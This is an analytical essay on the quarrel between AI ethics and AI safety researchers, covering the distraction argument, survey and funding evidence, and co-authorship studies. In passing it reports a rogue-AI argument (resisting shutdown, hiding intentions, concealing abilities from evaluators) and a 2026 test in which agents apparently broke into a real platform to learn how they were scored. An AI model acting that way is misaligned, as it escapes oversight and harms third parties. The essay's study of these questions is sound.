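At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

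Whittaker called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday. Flux (2023) criticised the New York Times for directing its readers towards a hypothetical apocalypse and away from the way AI entrenches oppression now. Many critics suspected the companies of protecting their autonomy, since an executive who talks about a distant catastrophe may hope that governments will leave today's products alone. This only partly fits Gieryn's third occasion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate two weeks earlier to license powerful models, which would add regulation, although licences can also keep out smaller competitors. Many of the scientists who signed also had no product to protect.

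In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's taskforce on advanced AI, had already warned in the Financial Times about a "race to God-like AI". Gina Helfrich, who works on technology ethics at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'* that the government was in thrall to the doomers. She says that people who shared her view organised the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit with more room for civil society and under-represented communities. She wanted governments to deal with harms such as the psychological damage to gig workers who screen disturbing material for AI companies, the water that large models use and the carbon they emit.

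Helfrich's description of the summit as focused on existential risk is a little unfair, because the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed there mentions bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. But her worry about who would define "safety" was reasonable. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is another example of expansion of authority, in this case over a government's working definition of risk.

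The angriest exchanges came in 2023, when governments were choosing what to regulate, as Gieryn would have predicted. I think this is only weak evidence for his view, because ChatGPT had just made AI front-page news and newspapers mostly report academic quarrels when something is at stake. Any list of public quarrels would therefore tend to support him.

### What the two sides argue

Many objections from AI ethics concern evidence. Critics say that AI safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without data, rarely explain how AI would kill everyone, and rely on comparisons with nuclear weapons. Bristow and colleagues, who collected the complaints of both fields, also report the objection that a group made up largely of affluent, highly educated white men defines risk and presents its own fears as humanity's. Bender's version of this objection is that AI is unlikely to harm elites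 unless it harms everyone else first.

Companies can also benefit from talk of extinction. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and it can give them influence over regulation. They can benefit in these ways without anyone lying. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, some AI ethics researchers mainly want AI safety researchers to acknowledge this benefit. The accusation has since spread beyond AI ethics. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who is unsympathetic to AI ethics, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for accelerationists, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and judged that Clark was sincere.

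AI safety researchers answer that the possible harm is enormous and takes several forms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts it into malicious use, races between developers, accidents in organisations, and rogue AI. Only rogue AI requires a machine that pursues its own goals against people's wishes.

Häggström argues step by step that AI could go rogue. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be surprising if nothing smarter were possible. The time left may be short. In 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, but by 2024 many estimates had dropped below ten. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. Whatever its goal, the system would have reasons to avoid being switched off, gather resources,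 and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved this, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it.

A critic can accept that each step is possible and still ask how likely they are together. If the outcome is everyone's death, even a small probability matters a great deal, but that reasoning would also justify spending heavily to prevent any imagined disaster that was terrible enough. Better evidence about dangerous behavior in real systems would help researchers estimate the odds of catastrophe. Even if they agreed on the odds, they could still disagree about how to spend money, because the two fields also tend to weigh harms differently. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety as broadly utilitarian, aiming to protect the largest number of people, including future ones. AI ethics gives priority to people who already carry the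 heaviest burdens.

AI safety researchers also complain that critics attack their motives instead of their arguments, and they cite many examples, including "fetish", "criti-hype" and "pseudo-religious". Häggström says that AI ethics researchers rarely explain why the case for existential risk is wrong. He then spends a section on psychological reasons they might dismiss it, such as years of repeating Terminator jokes, or a political outlook in which a disaster that kills rich and poor alike makes little sense. He labels this as speculation, but it is still the kind of focus on motives that AI safety researchers complain about.

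**The TESCREAL critique.** Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most ambitious attack on motives. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that expect technology to transform humanity or care a great deal about the far future. Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that these movements share people and ideas, and that their roots go back to eugenics. In their view, the people racing to build AGI and the people trying to make it safe belong to this same group of movements. Torres expects safety researchers to join the race as soon as they believe they have solved alignment.

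Defenders reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. Häggström calls Gebru and Torres's method "grievance archaeology" and accuses them of quoting Hinton selectively. They included his statement that superhuman AI was a more serious threat than bias, but left out his statement that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Yet Häggström grants that they have a point about the sociology. The heads of the leading labs signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and until about 2022 people in AI safety hardly dared to talk about slowing down.

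An idea's origins have some bearing on whom to trust with deciding what AI is for, but they aren't evidence about whether an AI system will escape control. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on those origins. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems for defined tasks. I think this argument deserves more attention than AI safety researchers have given it, since Häggström himself worries about models hiding their abilities from evaluators.

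In 2023 some critics dismissed language models as hype, calling them "spicy autocorrect". That view now looks mistaken, and the critics who thought language models could not become the basis of autonomous agents were wrong. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

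Progress in AI capabilities weakens the case for treating loss of control as science fiction, but other objections still stand. Philosophers can still argue about whether more capable models understand anything. The objections to biased or undocumented data in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper didn't depend on models staying weak. Greater capability also doesn't make anyone's estimate of extinction risk well-founded.

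### Who tells whom to be quiet

When he began his essay, Häggström expected to find each field accusing the other of taking all the attention. He concluded instead that calls for the other side to step back come "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. The exceptions he found were an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. He says people in AI safety almost never complain to him about the work of AI ethics itself, only about being told to stop talking.

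Häggström is probably right about the asymmetry, if the claim is kept narrow. Crawford's essay, the Nature editorial and the reply to the pause letter all called for less attention to speculative danger, and no comparably prominent text from AI safety calls for people to stop discussing bias. But he made no systematic count, relying instead on his reading and on conversations with people from his own side, who might not tell him everything they think. The asymmetry also has a simpler explanation than bad manners, which is that people who believe their field is losing the competition for attention have a reason to ask the other field to be quiet, while people who believe theirs is winning do not.

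People in AI safety do boundary-work in other ways. Bristow and colleagues report that members of the field have dismissed AI ethics as a fight over status, as politically one-sided "pet issues", and as less existentially serious than their own concerns. Some say that working only on algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which is close to the distraction charge in reverse. Some have also gloated about their press coverage. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction risk is another form of boundary-work.

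The dismissal of ethics work as non-technical is harder to document. Bristow and colleagues list disregard for AI ethics researchers' expertise among the complaints, but not this exact charge. Still, anyone who accepts the caricature of AI safety as technical and AI ethics as social will tend not to see a study of how a child-welfare office uses a prediction tool as real AI research. "Non-technical" is also a poor description of AI ethics, which has included mathematical definitions of fairness from the start.

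People in AI safety also experienced exclusion. One described a taboo under which "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person" and have more trouble getting a job. Some people in both fields remember being outsiders, which may be why each group is so quick to see the other as powerful.

### The factions of 2026

Even in 2023 the argument had more than two sides. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) distinguished people worried about the far future, people worried about present harm, and people motivated by revenue or national security. That October the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that treated the two fields as one opponent, listing both "tech ethics" and "existential risk" among the ideas he said were used to demoralise society.

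A forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, explains why three sides are so much harder to follow than two. On nearly every important question, two of them agree against the third:

- "Doomers" and "realists" (roughly, AI safety and AI ethics) agree that AI is dangerous and that "boosters" play this down.
- Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now.
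- Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing very fast and that AGI may be close.

People have paired AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism in all three possible ways. In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, teamed up with the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Bengio and Max Tegmark. Mitchell and LeCun argued that AI posed no existential risk. Häggström would rather see AI ethics and AI safety unite against the accelerationists, while Torres puts AI safety and accelerationism on the same side.

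By 2026 there were more factions, and NPR published a guide to them in September. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen notes that Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren had ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (He discloses that his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving.) Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between technology libertarians such as Musk and Andreessen and nationalist populists such as Bannon. In an interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun talks about "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power. Most of them protest or vote against data centres. A few people have turned violent, and Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026) reported that a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

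The companies also disagree with one another. Over two weeks in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, warning that AI could end humanity, an idea most academics had considered fringe a decade earlier. His posts drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and many members of Congress called for new regulation.

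Meanwhile, people in AI safety had begun to criticise one another in terms that Gebru and Torres would recognise. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, called the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies an "insider threat". He argues that a strict utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, no matter who has it. If AIs could be far happier and more numerous than people, such a person might accept a risk of human extinction to bring them about. He points to effective altruists in senior positions at AI companies and lists who has lived with or married whom at Anthropic. He prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which holds that people owe more to those with whom they have closer connections.

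The evidence for how many AI professionals would accept human extinction is thin. Hendrycks relies on the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% would be comfortable with it because AI would be morally superior, and a 2023 post by Critch on the same subject begins "From my recollection". Hendrycks also admits that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. A utilitarian who wanted a universe of happy AIs would still need to solve alignment, since a system with arbitrary goals would have no reason to make anyone happy. But some people in the industry have said openly that AI should succeed humanity. David Krueger raised a concern similar to Hendrycks's in testimony to Canadian MPs, which is on openparliament.ca.

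Hendrycks is excluding his effective altruist rivals from within by questioning their motives, as Gebru did in 2022. Unlike Gebru, he believes in the extinction risk and uses it to argue against them.

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" are still useful names for two research communities with their own conferences and habits, but they describe the public dispute in 2026 poorly. The sharper disagreements are over how fast to build AI, who should control it, and whether the companies can be trusted. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is hard to place in either camp, for example. He considers superintelligence a fairy tale, which would put him with the critics of AI safety. He also thinks OpenAI was negligent in running the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and compares the test to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing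 long enough to win a contest.

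## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

In 2023, after the open letters on AI risk, many critics repeated Kate Crawford's charge that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, but few offered evidence. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was more specific than most. She said ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

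Written out, the distraction argument goes like this:

1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk takes a growing share of them.
3. So work on present harms gets less than it would have got otherwise.

Limits on attention and money don't by themselves show that concern about catastrophe crowds out work on present harms, because the total can still grow. Calling that concern a "distraction" also assumes that the attention is misplaced. Moving some money towards preventing extinction could be right if the danger is large, even if work on bias suffers. If the danger is negligible, the money is wasted whether or not other work loses funding.

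### A fixed pool and a growing pool

Häggström describes two ways that concern about AI safety could affect AI ethics. If the two fields draw on a fixed pool of attention and money, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But concern about AI safety might also persuade people that the consequences of AI matter in general, which would enlarge the pool. AI ethics would then end up better off if enough of the new attention and money reached it.

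Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the two fields start with $100 million a year between them.

| $ million a year | AI safety | AI ethics | Total | AI ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| After, fixed pool | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| After, growing pool | 140 | 80 | 220 | 36% |

In the last row, funding for AI safety has risen by $100 million and total funding for the two fields has risen by $120 million, so AI ethics has $20 million more. AI ethics gains whenever each extra dollar for AI safety adds more than one dollar to the total.

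Both sides could cite that row, because AI ethics can hire more people than before but its share of funding has fallen by 24 percentage points. If a government gave out ten seats on an advisory panel in proportion to funding, AI ethics would drop from six seats to about four.

Before-and-after comparisons of funding can also mislead, because ChatGPT brought new money to almost everything connected with AI. If funding for AI ethics rose to $80 million but would have reached $90 million without any talk of extinction, the field lost $10 million even though its funding grew. The distraction argument is about this kind of loss, which nobody can observe directly.

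### What the public worries about

The best evidence against the argument comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed one group five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

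The existential headlines did change minds about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
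| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

The p-values are adjusted, which matters here because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. One result favours the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce this, but all 4,800 of its participants were American, whereas half of Study 2's 3,000 were British. Across all groups in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

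This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about whether the two topics compete for attention. Someone filling in a survey can rate every harm as serious, but an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of adding headlines about catastrophe, whereas critics worry more about those headlines replacing others. Five headlines are also a small dose compared with years of coverage. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title. In a University of Zurich press release, she said only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

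An earlier, much smaller experiment had similar results. For a four-week course project in 2023, Friedrich surveyed 82 students and varied whether they thought about AI safety or AI bias first. Those who started with AI safety were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias (a standardised effect of 0.23). Starting with bias had no significant effect on attitudes to AI safety. Students who worried about one also tended to worry about the other, with a correlation of 0.28, but with so few respondents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Friedrich also found no drop in support for research funding, although approving of funding in a survey is much easier than dividing a budget.

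In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether a new threat displaces an old one. They followed six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not fall. If AI is similar, people could keep worrying about biased algorithms while journalists and officials spent less time on them. Surveys of concern, like those of Hoes and Gilardi, would not detect that drop in attention.

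### Searches, grants, news and law

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety, compared several measures of attention and money before and after that spring's open letters. Organisations in AI ethics seemed to be doing well. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Several prominent critics of AI safety also gained followers on Twitter faster than before.

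Grunewald's search data are more mixed. He used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to try to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. He estimated that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in interest in existential risk raised searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 standard deviations and for the linguist Emily Bender by 0.4. Most of the other estimates were close to zero, but those for copyright (−0.3) and "AI ethics" (−0.1) were negative, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Searches for both topics were still at least one standard deviation higher after the letters than before, so if the model is right, both grew more slowly than they would have otherwise.

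The model is probably wrong, as Grunewald admits, because it assumes that no hidden cause affects several of these trends at once. Häggström also thinks there are too many confounders for strong conclusions, though he reads the results as pointing "quite clearly" to a net gain for AI ethics in 2023. That reading seems fair, but the results don't show whether the gain would have been larger without the letters. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a shift in their priorities might not have shown up by December.

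AI safety has attracted more money than AI ethics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that criticises one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites over $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, about three times the ten foundations' pledge. But this is evidence of crowding out only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. A donor motivated by extinction risk might instead have given the money to work on pandemics, or kept it.

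News coverage gives little sign that catastrophe has crowded out present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came up in 7.2% of them, discrimination and bias in 13.0%, and economic risks such as job losses in about a quarter. A language model did most of the sorting and plainly miscategorised about 15% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences mean little. The figures also combine the whole period, so they can't show whether bias received a smaller share of coverage in the spring of 2023.

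Whether catastrophe gets more attention than present harms in American law depends on what counts as catastrophe. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 federal documents, enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. Unfair discrimination appears in 87 of them, and AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes in only 38. But 123 mention dangerous capabilities, and 112 mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, which AI safety researchers also study. Some AI ethics concerns appear in few documents, with environmental harm in 38 and inequality and worse jobs in 36. Because these are totals for six years, they don't show whether attention to one subject reduced attention to another. At the state level, *Regulating AI* (2026) found that none of the AI committee reports it examined discussed AI pursuing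 its own goals, while 44% discussed misinformation.

The growing-pool model has its own weakness, because it only works if talk of extinction brings in people who then care about AI's other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience ten months later, but it is too early to say how many of those people will stay involved or whether any will take up the concerns of AI ethics.

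### Where the argument fails and where it survives

Most critics are vague about how attention to catastrophe would crowd out attention to present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use articles and interviews to reconstruct the mechanism as four claims about the effects of discussing existential risk. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether discussing existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

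- **It increases hype and investment.** Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.
- **It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation.** Executives are prominent, but they were powerful already. The tobacco and energy industries got their influence while playing down risks.
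- **It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.** Companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Frightening people about AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation.
- **It makes politicians legislate for the future.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. (Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".)

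Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They are convincing on causation, because critics have mostly pointed to two things that grew at the same time. Their evidence that attention to present harms held up is thinner. Much of it comes from Grunewald, so it doesn't confirm his findings independently. The California veto is also poor evidence of how politicians spent their time. The legislature had passed the bill, so its members and their staff had already spent time on it that they could have spent on something else. Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

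They concede that some distraction is possible and give a technical example. Someone worried about present harms may want a developer to remove biased and toxic material from its training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing about the main danger. A company could pay for both kinds of work, but if it has only one team and a deadline, the team has to choose.

The distraction argument is most plausible when the two fields compete for something in fixed supply, at least for a while. Donors can give more money and newspapers can print more articles about AI, but a summit has a set number of sessions, a legislative committee a set number of hearing days, and a government institute a set number of posts to fill in a given year. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights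 and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms, which is a reasonable defence, but Grunewald still counted the agenda as some evidence of crowding out.

None of the experiments tested this version. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, makes the same distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. For example, an official who has spent two years learning about rogue AI may not know whom to consult about a benefits algorithm.

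To test whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms, researchers would need to know how an institution with a fixed budget divided its jobs and meetings between the two, and what work it turned down. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a good case because the government decided that it would not focus on bias. Only the institute's budgets and hiring plans could show whether concern about extinction displaced work on bias or whether ministers dropped that work for other reasons.

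## How far apart the two fields are in their publications

Research papers are a better guide than newspaper quarrels to how thousands of researchers in AI ethics and AI safety spend their time, because the quarrels reveal only what a few prominent people think of the other field. Two recent studies used papers' author lists and texts to measure the distance between the fields. One looked at who writes papers with whom, and the other at how papers in each field treat the other. Both found a wide gap, but some of their most striking numbers mean less than they seem to.

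### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or natural language processing in general. The others are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which is about secure and trustworthy machine learning. They used two filters to find the papers on ethics and safety:

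1. They kept any paper that matched at least one of 216 keywords, 114 for safety (such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking") and 102 for ethics (such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing"). This left 11,831 papers. When they tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, they caught most of the right ones but also a great many wrong ones, with false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.
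2. They then had a language model check titles and abstracts and drop papers whose main subject was neither ethics nor safety. Its decisions agreed closely with their own on a sample of 120. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The keywords also determined each paper's field. A paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author's score combined all their papers, so a single paper from the other field was enough to make an author mixed.

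These labels are crude. "Testing" is a safety keyword, for example, so a paper about testing a hiring tool for racial bias could count as mixed even if it had nothing to do with AI safety. The language model removed irrelevant papers but didn't correct the labels of the rest. The "ethics" label also covers more than the community around FAccT and AIES. Only 1,349 of the papers came from those conferences, so more than half of the pure ethics papers came from somewhere else. Some of their authors study hate speech or misinformation and may not think of themselves as AI ethics researchers.

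Next, Roytburg and Miller built a network in which a tie joins two authors who have written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors. Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join people of the same group:

homophily = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE)

SS is the number of ties between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number between one of each. Homophily for safety alone is SS / (SS + SE), and for ethics alone it is EE / (EE + SE). Here is a small invented network:

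```
Ana ——— Ben
  \     /
   Chen ——— Dora ——— Eli
```

Ana, Ben and Chen work on safety, and Dora and Eli work on ethics. Four of the five ties between them are within a field, so overall homophily is 80%. It is 75% for safety (three of four ties) and 50% for ethics (one of two). The overall figure is higher than both because the tie between Chen and Dora counts only once in it, but counts against each field separately.

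In the real network, overall homophily was 83.1%, higher than the 73.5% for safety or the 68.2% for ethics, because each tie between the fields counts once in the overall figure but is included in both fields' percentages. For every 100 ties between the fields, those two percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) is 83.1%.

### Where the mixed authors went

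The sum works out exactly, which is a problem because it leaves no room for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Every cross-field tie must involve at least one mixed author, because a paper written by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords at the same time.

Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled this. They most likely put each mixed author on one side, presumably the one closer to that person's score. The same arithmetic also reproduces, to within rounding, the overall figures they got after removing the best-connected authors from the network, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they did sort authors this way, they go too far in describing the 83.1% as ties between people "exclusively focused" on one field, because many of those people have probably published on both.

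If these authors had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about 51% of ties would have stayed on one side, going by the same figures. The actual share was higher, but part of the difference comes from the method. The labels and the ties come from the same papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together get identical scores and count as a same-field pair, whatever the papers are about. Roytburg and Miller found that their result was well above chance when they compared it with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or rewired the ties. But shuffling breaks up those pairs, so the comparison can't separate a preference for one's own field from the effect of the labelling.

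A few large projects with long author lists can also change the result a good deal. A paper with 30 authors can add 435 ties to the network, the same number as 145 papers with three authors each.

The gap is smaller if one links papers instead of people. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, homophily fell to 71.2% overall and 46.5% for safety, meaning that more than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. Someone who writes once with each group connects both groups' papers, even if the other members never work together.

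### Distance and bridge authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps, or hops, it takes to get from one author to another. A co-author is one hop away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. This is the share of pairs they could connect:

| Pair of authors | Within 3 hops | Within 5 hops | Within 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
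| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that 16.9% of cross-field pairs were within five hops, compared with the 21.5% expected in a network with the same ties but random field labels. However, in the same data, an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five hops of a safety author than of another ethics author. AI ethics is loosely connected internally, which accounts for some of the apparent distance between the fields. By seven hops, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

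The 21.5% is also a doubtful baseline. Shuffling labels among a fixed set of authors doesn't change how many pairs are within five hops of each other, so the expected figure should equal the average for all pairs. Weighting the three five-hop figures by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors gives an average of about 18.6%. The shuffle probably also gave labels to mixed authors, who tend to have written more papers and so have more connections, which would raise the average. Without mixed authors, the share of cross-field pairs within five hops would be less than two percentage points below what chance predicts, instead of almost five.

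The study's other well-known claim is about bridge authors, researchers whose co-authorships connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels so that they no longer meant anything, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Research networks generally have a few prolific people in the middle, and the shortest route between almost any two groups goes through them.

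Roytburg and Miller's results don't support their claim that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile. In both the earlier and published versions of their paper, they write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the comparison networks when they removed top authors, but their figures show that it fell less. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths going through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network. It fell by slightly more with shuffled labels, from 86.4% to 47.5%, and by far more in the rewired network, from 77.0% to 18.3%. The share for the top 1% did drop to zero after 100 removals, but those removals included everyone in the original top 1%, and the same thing happened in both comparison networks. The abstract of the July 2026 publication also mistakenly attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers,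 while the results are for 5% of authors.

Prolific authors seem to work across the divide more than others. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected people, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

### How papers treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled a collection that matches the two communities more closely. For AI ethics, they took every FAccT and AIES paper from 2018 to July 2025. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined an earlier review with papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The collection contains 3,550 papers, about half from each field.

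In the latest version of the study, a language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, whether it agrees with them or not. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of AI ethics | Share of AI safety |
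|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | All the rest | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A confronting paper might argue that people who worry about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. A coexisting paper includes the other field's concerns without discussing where the fields disagree, for example by treating fairness and alignment as separate tasks. A bridging paper discusses the disagreement and tries to put it to use.

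95.4% of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but a score of 1 can't show a refusal. A paper on mislabelled training data has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. Most papers in most fields don't discuss neighbouring fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't compare these two fields with another neighbouring pair, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

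AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to confront the other field, and AI safety papers were about twice as likely to coexist or bridge. This fits Häggström's impression, formed without a systematic count, that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. But only 26 of the AI ethics papers, about one in 68, confronted AI safety. AI safety papers also referred to the other field more often (40% against 25%), but most of these references were superficial.

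Papers that engaged with the other field often discussed value alignment, the problem of whose values a system should follow. About 31% of both bridging and confronting papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. Reward modelling, a way of training a system on people's preferences, came up in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confronting ones and 10% of disengaged ones. Bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as which moral views to train into a model, while confronting papers express doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target.

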